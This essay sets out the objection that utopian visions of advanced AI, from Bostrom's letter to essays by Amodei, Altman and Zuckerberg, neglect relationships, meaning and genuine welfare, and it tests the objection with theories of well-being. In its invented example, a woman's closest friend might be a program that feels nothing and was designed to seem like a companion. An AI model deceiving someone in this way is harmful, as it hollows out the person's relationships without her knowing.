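# Visions of a good future after advanced AI, and the objection that they neglect the quality of human life

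## The objection and the ideas it depends on

Philosophers and the heads of AI companies have published accounts of how good human life could become if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) goes well. They describe an end to most disease, abundant goods for everyone, far more capable bodies and minds, and sometimes an enormous number of people. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely and govern it well, and he expects human labour to become obsolete as a result. Critics object that such accounts give too little weight to relationships, meaning and whether the promised welfare is real. The objection takes most of its terms from the philosophy of well-being, which is much older than AI.

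Joan is an invented woman of sixty who lives in a future of this kind. Medicine has cured the arthritis that crippled her mother. Food, housing and travel cost her nothing, and nobody has needed her work since she stopped keeping accounts for a builders' merchant at forty-five. In the mornings she translates her grandmother's letters from Portuguese, which she is learning in order to read them. In the evenings she writes to Rui, a man in Porto who helps her with the dialect and has become her closest friend. Her son lives nearby but calls less than he used to. She tells anyone who asks that she is happy.

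Even with disease cured and goods free, this life could still go badly. Her son might lose touch with her completely, since neither of them needs the other for anything. She might get discouraged about translating the letters once she realizes that a machine could translate the whole box in a second. And Rui might be a program that was designed to keep her company and feels nothing, and she might never find out.

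### Three theories of well-being

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity, for example, may be a good act whether or not it is good for the giver. Health is only part of well-being. Well-being can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony that is worse for the person than no life at all. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which imply different assessments of Joan's life.

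Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and on that measure Joan does well. Her joints do not hurt and her evenings are pleasant. Whether Rui exists makes no difference to her well-being as long as the letters keep coming and she suspects nothing. Bentham's measure also gives great weight to length of life. In the encyclopedia's example, a soul in heaven must choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth *h* in total and the oyster's pleasure is worth a small amount *e* each year, then on Bentham's measure the oyster's life is better once it lasts longer than *h*/*e* years. Many people would refuse the oyster's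 life however long it lasted, though some accept that it would be better.

John Stuart Mill tried to avoid the conclusion of the oyster example by counting a pleasure's quality as well as its duration and intensity. He held that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more, by its nature, than any amount of basic animal pleasure, and he would presumably have ranked Joan's mornings with the letters above many hours of idle amusement. Critics have long replied that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then nobility has value apart from pleasure and the theory is no longer hedonism. A better-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience she likes while cutting her off from reality.

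On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Joan wants a friend, not just the feeling of having one, so if Rui is a program that cannot be a friend to anybody, her desire goes unfulfilled even if she never finds out. Desire theories owe much of their standing to welfare economists, who found pleasure hard to measure but could infer preferences from people's choices and measure them in money. That history partly explains why greater wealth can look so much like greater well-being.

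The simplest version of the theory adds up fulfilled desires over a lifetime. Derek Parfit devised a counterexample that is directly relevant to a world of free goods. In it, a drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, and it is free and always available. Someone who takes it will have one more fulfilled desire every day for the rest of her life, but it is hard to see what she has gained. Defenders can respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. But people form those desires from what they know. The encyclopedia describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of being a cook or a gardener. Joan's grandchildren, who have never known anyone to need their work, might be in a similar position.

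Some theorists count as good for a person only what she wants and would still want if she knew all the relevant facts. People still disagree about John Rawls's example of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some think that counting grass is the best life for her, and others think the case shows that wanting something cannot be what makes it good.

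Those who draw that second moral tend towards an objective-list theory, which holds that several things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but leaves out appreciating beauty and living a morally good life. Joan has plenty of pleasure, and she has a friend if Rui counts as one. Her Portuguese is knowledge, though perhaps not important knowledge, and it is unclear whether her translation is a significant achievement when a machine could do it at once. Her autonomy depends on who decides how her town is run, which the description of her life did not mention.

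The usual complaint against objective list theories is that they are elitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories partly accommodate this complaint by counting friendship or knowledge only when the person also enjoys or desires it. Hooker rejects the idea that goods add to well-being only in combination. The encyclopedia adds that a theory could be both elitist and true, and that even a very demanding list gives nobody the right to interfere in how another person lives.

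The three families of theories often support the same recommendations for different reasons. A hedonist may value friendship as highly as Hooker does, because lonely people are miserable. So one can make much of the objection without rejecting hedonism, by arguing that people would be unhappy in a future with little companionship. But a hedonist cannot say that Joan is worse off for being deceived about Rui if the deception never affects how she feels.

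### Meaning, purpose and the number of lives

Meaning in life is what makes a life matter or have a point, as distinct from how pleasant it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), revised in June 2026, reports wide agreement among analytic philosophers that meaning is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and differs from both happiness and moral rightness. The admiration Van Gogh's paintings won after his death seems to have added meaning to his life, when nothing could go well or badly for him any more. Matthew Hammerton's *The Good Life Paradox* compares two people on their deathbeds. One lived long and comfortably among family and friends, with varied pleasures and achievements, and the other took up a fight for justice that required great sacrifice. The comfortable life may well have gone better for the person living it while the other had more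 meaning.

A minority of philosophers think that when people talk about meaning, they are really talking about the objective side of well-being. The objection can hold whether or not this is right. If meaning is part of well-being, an account that neglects it gets well-being wrong. If meaning is separate, an account might get well-being exactly right and still miss much of what people want from their lives.

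The usual examples of what gives a life meaning are love and friendship, the search for knowledge, and creative work. Susan Wolf's formula is "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." In other words, a person has to care about something that is worth caring about. Joan cares about the letters, so on Wolf's view the remaining question is whether they are worth spending her mornings on. Most theories that count worth separately from caring also require the person to do something, by choosing, making or helping. A few recent writers disagree and hold that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning.

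Purpose is a narrower idea than meaning. People have a purpose when they have a reason to do something because it achieves an end they care about. A man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head has a purpose, since he cares about the number and his efforts maintain it, but few people would call his life meaningful for that reason. Philosophers' ideas of meaning include fulfilling higher purposes, but also deserving admiration, having an effect on the world and living a life that makes sense as a story. Joan could therefore lose her purpose in translating, once a machine has translated the contents of the box, and keep whatever meaning comes from loving her grandmother's language. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom treats the loss of paid work as the shallower problem and worries more about "deep redundancy", in which machines make even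 private efforts such as exercise and study unnecessary.

The quality of lives is also separate from their number. If *n* people have an average well-being of *a*, their total well-being is *n* × *a*. Utilitarians, who hold that people morally ought to make this total as large as possible, have a strong reason to care about *n*. But if the population became a thousand times larger and the average stayed the same, Joan's life would be as good for her as before. An author who shows that the future could contain trillions of people still has to explain what would make their average well-being high.

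### The argument and its two readings

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. The accounts promise mainly health, wealth, ability, pleasure and large numbers of lives.
2. A good life also needs close relationships, meaning and welfare that is not hollow.
3. Relationships, meaning and welfare of that kind do not follow from health, wealth, ability, pleasure and numbers, and the same technology may damage them.
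4. So the accounts leave out, or overrate, much of what they claim to describe.

Premise 1 is a claim about texts, so one can check it by reading them. Because the premise includes the word "mainly", a single sentence about love in a long essay on medicine would not make it false.

Premise 2 is a claim about value. Hollow welfare is apparent well-being that lacks something it needs in order to be valuable, such as truth, depth or a conscious subject. Joan's evenings are hollow in this sense if Rui is a program and friendship requires someone at the other end. A hedonist would reject that example but could accept that a society of machines that act delighted and feel nothing is hollow, because it contains no pleasure. The rest of the premise has support inside the AI companies. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google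 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes human flourishing as spanning physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. The paper is about designing AI systems and stresses that cultures disagree about the good life, so its list is better evidence that the premise is widely shared than that it is true.

Premise 3 makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the promised goods do not bring the missing ones with them. This is true of wealth almost by definition. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as its example of an instrumental good, valuable only as a means to something else, and people can have a means without using it. Nearly everyone counts pleasure as good in itself, so the critic has to say that it is a part of a good life which people mistake for the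 whole. The second claim is that the technology may do harm, for instance if programs like Rui replace human friends. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly warn that a system trained towards a single proxy for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it ought to serve.

The objection concludes that an account of a good future leaves something out or overrates the future it describes. To support the first claim, a critic needs to show only that health and wealth do not bring friendship and meaning with them. The second claim also requires showing that friendship and meaning would be scarce in that future, and that they matter enough for their scarcity to make those lives much less good than the author claims.

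This gives a weak and a strong reading of the objection. On the weak reading, the accounts describe only some of what makes a life good. On the strong reading, the futures they describe would be bad to live in. Joan's life would count as bad if, despite its health and ease, it had less in it that matters than an ordinary life today, even if it were still better than no life at all.

The strong reading of the objection can still apply to an account when the weak one doesn't. If a book describes a world in which machines do everything better than people and make easier company, adding a long and thoughtful chapter on friendship and purpose would fix the omission, but Joan's son would still have no need to call. A writer who discusses only medicine, on the other hand, may leave out love because people will see to that for themselves, as they always have, and the future that writer has in mind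 might be a very good one. A critic who has shown that the essay omits love still has to show that people in that future would go without it.

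## How philosophers of the long-term future describe a good life

Premise 1 of the objection, that the accounts promise mainly health, wealth, ability, pleasure and large numbers of lives, fits some philosophical accounts much better than others. Several come from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to live longer and extend their physical and mental abilities. Nearly all of the accounts mention love, but they differ in how large a part love, friendship and purpose play in the life they describe.

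### Long life, larger minds and pleasure

The best-known of these accounts is *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), in which the reader's possible future self asks the reader to help bring him into existence. Bostrom first drafted the letter around 2006, published it in an ethics journal in 2008 and revised it in 2020. The narrator asks for three transformations, all of which depend on technology, but offers no blueprint or timetable.

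The narrator begins with making life secure. He says seventy years are too few to get seriously started, because a soul takes longer to mature. He wants people to attack the causes of early death, such as infection, violence, malnutrition, heart failure and cancer, and to put their greatest effort into stopping ageing. In time, he says, they will move their minds into something more durable than a body. If a life is good, he considers it premature to die before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

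The second transformation enlarges the mind. The narrator asks the reader to imagine a world without music, and then to wonder what other goods people miss because they cannot perceive them. He wants people to develop music, humour, spirituality, mathematics, eroticism, art, nurturing, narration and gossip. People do several of these mostly with one another, so he means more than raw intelligence. He values the mind because people without insight will lose their way, and because Utopia itself will exist only in conscious experience.

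The third transformation raises well-being, including pleasure. The narrator says that a few grains of pleasure are worth more than a king's treasure, and that the people of Utopia sprinkle it in their tea. One drop of this feeling, he says, would make up for a whole human life. But he warns that suffering has deep roots in the brain and every emotion has a function, so people should not engineer their feelings until they are wise enough to do it well.

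Long life, ability and pleasure are three of the five items in premise 1, and the narrator gives each its own transformation. *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, an admiring post on the blog Qualia Computing, reads the letter in the same way. The blogger praises Bostrom for leaving out nothing of crucial importance, since the letter covers superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness. The philosopher David Pearce called these the three "supers" of transhumanism, and a person could have all three without knowing anybody else.

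The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes more about how people treat each other. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, describes how persecution and intolerance have declined over centuries while personal freedom and political equality have grown. Ord thinks even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among the remaining injustices. At the start of the book, he writes that humanity has enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice forever and to reach "heights of flourishing unimaginable today". Premise 1's list doesn't include freedom or justice, so the premise describes Ord's view less well than that of Bostrom's narrator.

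Ord also distinguishes the quality of lives from their number. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, he discusses how high the quality of each life could be and what people could achieve. But a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can both accept the words "flourishing" and "quality", because each will interpret them differently. A reader can't tell from these words whether Joan's friendship with Rui would count towards the quality of her life.

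### Love in a moment and love over years

Bostrom's letter contains scenes of love and friendship. Near the beginning, the narrator asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss and suggests it might have been a burst of inspiration, the ecstasy of love, a triumph with true friends, a conversation on a terrace at night, a melody, or a prayer that seemed to reach someone. Half of these need another human being. Later he lists "the loves" among the things he has known, alongside rusted leaves and toothpaste-tube designs. He describes society in Utopia in one sentence, as an unfinished tapestry whose weavers are equal to its threads.

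Bostrom added some of this when he revised the letter. In the 2010 text that the Qualia Computing post reproduces, the catalogue includes lives and leaves but not loves, the friends who share the triumph are "good" rather than "true", and the sentence about society does not yet include life and adventure. These changes are small, and the passage on pleasure stayed nearly the same.

The love scenes mostly remind the reader how good a human being can feel. The narrator says of his own life that he has read every library in the blink of an eye and experienced human life in slums, palaces, deserts and offices. He mentions no friend, partner or child of his own. A letter from Joan about her life would probably be mostly about Rui and her son.

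The narrator also gives people alive now more purpose than he gives people in Utopia. He tells his readers to research, build, redouble their effort and become master builders, but apart from a mention of games, he doesn't say what anyone in Utopia is trying to accomplish.

One could defend the narrator by pointing out that he distrusts his own vocabulary. He says that "happy" and "bliss" are words for human experience, and that what he feels is as far beyond feeling as his thoughts are beyond thought. He may have something that includes friendship and is better than it, but a reader can't tell from his words.

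In *Letter to Utopia*, Andy Miah (2007) answers an early version of the letter as the reader's present-day self. He likes the three transformations "very much" and thinks people are on the way to achieving them, but he is less sure that he wants uninterrupted bliss. He writes that the ecstasy of love sounds like young love, which is only one kind. He has been with the same partner for some time and feels that their love grows stronger every day. They have also been through hardship together, and he cannot easily separate it from the happiness they have shared.

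Miah does not recommend suffering in general. He says people would be right to seek the difficulty of raising a child but wrong to seek a lifetime of kidney stones. He has also learned from extremely banal times. The narrator speaks as if happiness were his highest goal, but to Miah he seems reconciled with the world in some richer way, so Miah asks him, "What is happiness for you?"

Miah's example shows that the letter leaves out a kind of love that many people value. He cherishes his relationship partly for its history, which a stronger feeling could not replace. The example is weaker evidence that love needs hardship, because he describes one relationship that lasted, and people whose relationships broke under strain might say something different. Bostrom's programme could even help him. Longer lives would give couples more time to build a history, and curing kidney stones would not make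 raising children any easier. The narrator does not mention whether anybody in Utopia raises children.

Miah also asks who chose the narrator to speak for everyone, whether peace required suppressing some ideas and ways of living, and whether animals share in the Utopia. He wonders where its people go next, or whether they have only maintenance left to do. In a postscript, he reports a second letter, from the narrator's successors, saying that everything has gone wrong and he should ignore the first. The postscript is a joke, but the first letter does rest entirely on the word of a narrator whom nobody can question.

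### Visions too large to describe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of a very good future into concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete utopias describe the future in specific and usually familiar human terms. Most literary utopias are concrete, and so is his friend's plan to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Sublime utopias emphasise how far the future lies beyond present understanding. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's letter the best picture of a sublime utopia he has come across.

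Carlsmith thinks that concrete utopias are too small. They tend to take current life, remove its problems and add a favourite style, and they rarely allow for minds with much greater capacities. He compares this to apes looking forward to becoming human because of the bananas. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but have less content, which he illustrates with heaven. Some people picture angels singing and a reunion with their families, while others speak of eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can grasp. The second description is harder to dismiss as narrow, but it contains less that people recognisably want. "Incomprehensibility drains content," he writes, and a completely incomprehensible vision leaves nothing to picture.

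That admission is important for testing premise 1. An author who says only that the future will be unimaginably good has described neither love nor pleasure, and so has not neglected love in favour of pleasure. But the reader has no reason to think that this future includes love.

Carlsmith keeps some content in his account by extrapolating from life's best moments. He starts with experiences of joy, love or beauty in which people discover that something they care about can be much better than they had realised. Since these experiences happened in human brains, they are physically possible, and he treats them as close to proof that life can be at least as good as the best that anyone has felt.

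Carlsmith also argues that a careful effort to explore the possible kinds of mind would find states far better than any yet known. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at no more than a few hundred metres per second, and he says that none of these figures is near a physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already make a dramatic difference to how life feels, and relatively small changes in brain structure and cell count separate ants from mice and mice from humans. He grants that this evidence does not strictly prove his conclusion.

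The objection he takes most seriously is that human beings may not care, or be able to care, about anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. The vast range of possible experiences would then exist but be worth little to them.

A related difficulty is that going further in a good direction does not always make things better. Warming a bath improves it only until the water scalds. Carlsmith has to assume that life can keep improving well beyond the human range in the direction of our best moments, and we can't establish that from the moments themselves. The assumption is at least natural for experiences of beauty or joy, but it isn't clear what the direction would be for friendship. Two friends who have had a wonderful evening could go on to have more evenings together, become more honest with each other, or connect their brains so closely that they stopped being two people.

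Carlsmith says his method could apply to relationships and communities, but he works it out only for peak experiences. Throughout the essay, he lists love with joy, wisdom and consciousness as things that could grow enormously. He cites the eighth chapter of Ord's book on how much good life the future could hold and on how narrow present ideas about possible minds are, but he does not describe a friendship between two such minds. He is brief because he thinks people should now protect the chance of a very good future and leave the details to a wiser and safer species.

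Carlsmith recommends the 2008 text of Bostrom's letter over the revision, which lacks some of his favourite parts. In one of the missing passages, the narrator tells the reader to look again at yellowing photographs and calls the memory of a best moment "fading proof" of a higher life. Carlsmith bases his argument on that idea of proof. In the revised letter, the narrator asks the reader only to keep a door from closing.

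### Challenge, discovery and other people's reality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked what a future needs besides pleasure before Bostrom drafted his letter. In *Fun theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) lists questions such as whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would need artificial danger to have fun, and whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the highest form of existence. In later essays he answered the last question with a firm no. Those essays appear on the forum LessWrong, whose own reference page, also titled *Fun theory*, describes the project's aims as letting people enjoy life once all their needs are easy to satisfy and avoiding the dull utopias of literature.

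In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take one. When Stock answered that the pill would be far more fun than doing the science, Yudkowsky agreed but still refused.

He argues that all value can be reduced to happiness only if happiness is the only thing that matters in every decision, not just a factor in most decisions or even the most important one. He gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while he writes. He values the pain relief for its own sake, but it may not be his main reason for taking the pill, since he also wants to get on with writing.

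Yudkowsky places no value on objects that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever sees them. For him, a scientific discovery has its full value only when someone really discovers something and takes joy in it. This is close to Susan Wolf's formula for meaning, in which a person cares about something worth caring about. He applies the same test to love. People who fell in love with mindless simulations would disturb him even if they never found out. His list of separate values includes art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship.

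The Qualia Computing post objects to Yudkowsky from the hedonist side, calling it a "severe delusion" to locate value in what an experience is about rather than in how it feels. Yudkowsky's logical point shows only that hedonists have a demanding claim to prove. Beyond that, he relies on his own moral intuitions, which a committed hedonist need not share. But premise 1 requires only that he promise something other than pleasure, and the objection confirms that he does.

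In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) sets out a long list of requirements for a utopia. He advises writers to picture an ordinary day for someone who has had time to get used to living there. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but he might feel differently two months later. Utopia should therefore remove drudgery and make room for challenges. People should keep encountering new things, and they should do things with their own brains and hands, as hunter-gatherers did when they strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes. Their choices should also have lasting consequences, because a series of great video games does not add up to a life story.

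In one of his laws, Yudkowsky anticipated by fifteen years the problem that Bostrom calls deep redundancy. He holds that human minds should not have to compete as equals with vastly superior ones, since most people dislike being overshadowed. In his view, either people's emotions must change so that they don't mind being unnecessary, or the superior minds must keep well away from what people are doing. He also warns that having a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses to take it. Joan faces this problem every morning with her grandmother's letters.

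Yudkowsky expects a good world to have few victims left to rescue, so altruists would need to find purpose in other things. He suggests friends and family, truth and freedom, and common projects. He thinks the size of modern society already makes some of this difficult. Early humans lived in bands of around fifty and had some control over their band's politics. People now compare themselves with billions of others, and few are ever the best at anything.

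### Companions made to order and the skills of friendship

Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of relationships, *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), begins with a chat-room joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would greatly raise most people's standard of living. Yudkowsky uses "catgirl" for any romantic partner that is made to order and has no consciousness. He accepts the scenario as a lower bound on how fun a future should be, and says that anyone whose grand vision is less fun should choose the lair instead. But he then argues that the companions would be a terrible idea.

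He reasons that brains are the most complicated things people deal with, and that romance draws on abilities people also need for friendship, negotiation and rivalry. Sympathy links two minds, so one person smiles or winces when the other does. If people redirected the pleasure of romance to partners with no minds, they would lose the most complex thing they enjoy doing, and human life would become simpler. He imagines men and women retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with ideal companions, and finds that "kind of sad". He would prefer small changes to what both sexes want or how they behave, enough to remove most of the needless frustration while people go on loving partners who were not designed for them.

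A commenter on the essay replied that a designed partner need not be simple. A chess computer has no mind, but it really does play to win, and the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. This reply works if complexity is all that matters, because a sufficiently elaborate program would then do as well as a person. Yudkowsky's earlier essay gives him a better answer. By its test, love for something mindless lacks part of its value, however complicated the thing is. Yudkowsky admits, though, that he cannot show that his wish for humankind to stay together should bind people who do not share it.

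In *Characterising utopia* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo explicitly criticises transhumanists for neglecting relationships. He writes that they describe better futures through the traits of individuals, such as happiness, longevity and intelligence, although most people put their relationships first when asked what makes their lives meaningful. As an example, he quotes a summary of transhumanist hopes from an FAQ by Bostrom. The quotation lists love, between pleasure and the appreciation of art, as something for which a person might have a greater capacity.

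Ngo divides his catalogue into individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole. He wants society to tackle loneliness as seriously as it has tackled scientific problems, by helping each person find company that suits them and supporting those who struggle to form relationships. He also wants people to learn how to be good friends, which he considers more valuable than almost anything taught in classes. Much longer lives would let friends part for ages knowing they could meet again, and let people see many generations of their descendants. He suggests having many different measures of success, so that nobody comes last on all of them and competing for status causes less misery.

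Ngo also connects relationships with purpose. In a utopia, it would be much harder to transform a stranger's life than it is today, because strangers would already be doing well, but people could still make a difference to those close to them. He also wants everyone to have goals that are difficult but achievable, since he doubts the best desires are those one can satisfy without effort.

Ngo presents these proposals as a list and acknowledges that they do not form one coherent story. A list lets him include closeness, freedom, tradition and constant novelty without specifying how much of one people would give up to get another. He does name some of the conflicts, and is unsure whether people should have more privacy or much less, how far minds should merge, and whether a life of pure pleasure would be good.

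### Where the charge of neglect holds

The table compares the views in the works discussed here. It lists Miah as a critic because he does not describe a future of his own.

| Author | Pleasure | Relationships | Meaning and purpose | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in the letter | The centre of the third transformation | Remembered moments of love and friendship; one sentence on society | Work for present-day readers | Anyone the narrator loves, and anything he is trying to do |
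| Miah | Doubts about constant bliss | Love that has grown through hardship | Insight from dull and painful times | A future of his own |
| Ord, in the passages above | Part of an undefined "flourishing" | Freedom, equality and an end to injustice | Great achievements | What the quality of a life consists of |
| Carlsmith | Peak experiences as evidence of what is possible | Love as something that could deepen | Hope and purpose for people now | How anyone would spend a day |
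| Yudkowsky | One value among several | Real partners, family, friends and small groups | Challenge, self-reliance and common projects | A world that meets every requirement at once |
| Ngo | Many kinds of happiness, some of them new | A third of the catalogue | Growth, hard goals and helping those close by | How the proposals fit together |

Premise 1 is a fair description of Bostrom's letter. The narrator mentions love, but he builds his whole appeal around long life, a larger mind and more pleasure, and the 2020 revisions did not change that. The charge is also partly fair to Carlsmith, who says his method could cover relationships but then applies it to single experiences. A milder charge applies to Ord, who promises lives of high quality in his short statements without saying there what the quality consists of.

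Yudkowsky and Ngo are counterexamples to the claim that this literature as a whole neglects the quality of human life. Both give relationships and purpose a large place, and Yudkowsky's main essays on the subject date from 2009, only a year after Bostrom's letter was published. People within the tradition made the criticism that it forgets love long before the critics who now apply it to the whole tradition.

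So the weak form of the objection, that these accounts leave something out, fails for Yudkowsky and Ngo. The strong form, that the futures themselves would be bad to live in, gets some support from both. Yudkowsky ends his list of laws by leaving it to the reader to satisfy them all at once, so he has said what a good future needs without showing that such a future is possible. Ngo suspects that material progress often gets in the way of social life, because people who spend less time securing necessities can be more individualistic and have more time to compete for status. He includes a lack of shared adversity among the possible obstacles to deep trust, which is close to what Miah said about his own relationship. Ngo says he does not know how to solve this problem.

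## What the heads of AI companies promise people

The heads of AI companies write for a wider audience than Bostrom or Ngo do, and they have more say in what gets built. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have each described the life they expect AI to bring, and each has a product to sell. All three mention family or friends, but they disagree about whether AI will change these relationships and whether people will still have useful work.

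### Amodei's five areas

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He covers the five areas where he says AI could do most to improve the quality of human life directly: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Critics accuse such writers of neglecting work and meaning, so his essay is a good test of premise 1.

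Amodei's method comes from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence helps only where a lack of intelligence is holding things up. He thinks a lack of intelligence often holds up biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments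 have to wait for the results of others.

He applies the same estimate to neuroscience and expects cures or much better treatments for most mental illness. He says hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as depression, addiction and schizophrenia, and billions more struggle with milder problems. He also expects people's emotional abilities to grow. Critics who treat medicine and love as separate subjects can miss that these gains would probably help relationships too, since someone who recovers from severe depression may find it much easier to be a friend or a parent.

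Amodei is less confident about the next two areas. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the rich world and did little for the poor. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. If democracies keep the lead in AI, he hopes for fairer courts and for an AI that helps each person get everything the government legally owes them. Premise 1 leaves out rights and freedom, so it describes Amodei's view incompletely, as it did Ord's.

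The section on work and meaning in Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is about 900 words long, less than half the length of the one on biology. Most of it is about how people would get an income and how society might organise an economy that no longer needs them. One main paragraph, of some 240 words, is about meaning itself. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* gives the length of the whole essay as 14,000 words. Amodei says he is brief because he lacks clear answers, not because he doesn't care about the subject.

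In that paragraph, he argues that a task can keep its meaning even when an AI would do it better. He points out that hardly anyone is the world's best at anything, and few people seem to mind. He enjoys video games, swimming, walking and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value. He expects people to keep spending years on difficult projects, such as doing research or trying to become Hollywood actors. He also writes that "meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor".

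With that sentence, Amodei accepts much of premise 2. If relationships are the main source of meaning, it seems odd that his essay says so little about what five or ten years of powerful AI would do to them. This may be because he looks for problems that more intelligence would solve quickly, and medicine has many of them. Two friends who have drifted apart are more likely to lack time, health or the willingness to call than to lack intelligence.

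Near the end of the essay, Amodei lists the changes he thinks will move people to tears if they all happen: the defeat of most diseases, more biological and cognitive freedom, billions of people lifted out of poverty, and a renaissance of democracy and human rights. He leaves out only one of his five areas, work and meaning. In his 2026 essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that has reached adulthood. He includes work and meaning among the areas where AI could bring enormous advances, but he adds nothing to the dream.

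A reply in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge accepts, for the sake of argument, that people work out how to control AI, and agrees with most of Amodei's predictions. Its author still considers the future they describe a nightmare, because artificial geniuses would make progress that people could not follow, and humans would go from "active participants to passive spectators". Amodei's examples don't address this worry. He can enjoy biking up a mountain when others are faster, but he might still mind if no human ever again contributed to a scientific discovery.

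Amodei compares us to hunter-gatherers, who he says might have thought that life without hunting and its rituals would be meaningless, and might have seen no purpose in a well-fed technological society. They would have been wrong, and we may be making the same mistake about our descendants, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that their lives will be empty. But the farmers and factory workers who came after the hunters also did things that other people needed. The comparison shows that people can replace one kind of useful work with another, but it is much weaker evidence about a society in which no human work is useful.

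### Altman on families and lakes

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that the takeoff has started, that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this has been much less weird than one might expect. He thinks the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", because people will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes.

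Altman therefore seems to agree with the critics about what matters most, but he promises only that people will "still" have these things. Amodei expects medicine to become far better, whereas Altman expects family life to carry on. His sentence would be true even of Joan, whose son presumably loves her but calls less than he used to. Altman also assumes, contrary to premise 3, that AI will not damage love, and his sentence gives no reason to think that family life would be safe from a technology that changes so much else.

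Much of the published criticism of Altman's essay questions whether the future he describes is likely, not whether it would be good to live in. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that he treats AI as all upside. Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes his line about families and lakes as a sign that the people running the big AI companies are out of touch with reality.

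### Zuckerberg's agent for everyone

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, promises everyone a personal AI agent that understands their goals and works on them day and night. Chan and Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press describe the agent as all-knowing and say it strives to improve every aspect of its owner's life. Zuckerberg had set out the basic idea in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), where he contrasted AI that empowers individuals with AI that replaces "large swaths of society".

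The agent would look after its owner's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. People would also have a patient tutor in every subject, tools for making films and software, and treatments designed for their own biology. Zuckerberg expects all this to bring closer relationships and abundant personal agency, creative expression, prosperity and health.

He uses the word "relationships" three times in the essay, each time as one item in a list. He uses "purpose" to mean the purpose of superintelligence, which in his view is invention. The trade publication PPC Land counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words, and none of "advertising", which brings in most of Meta's revenue.

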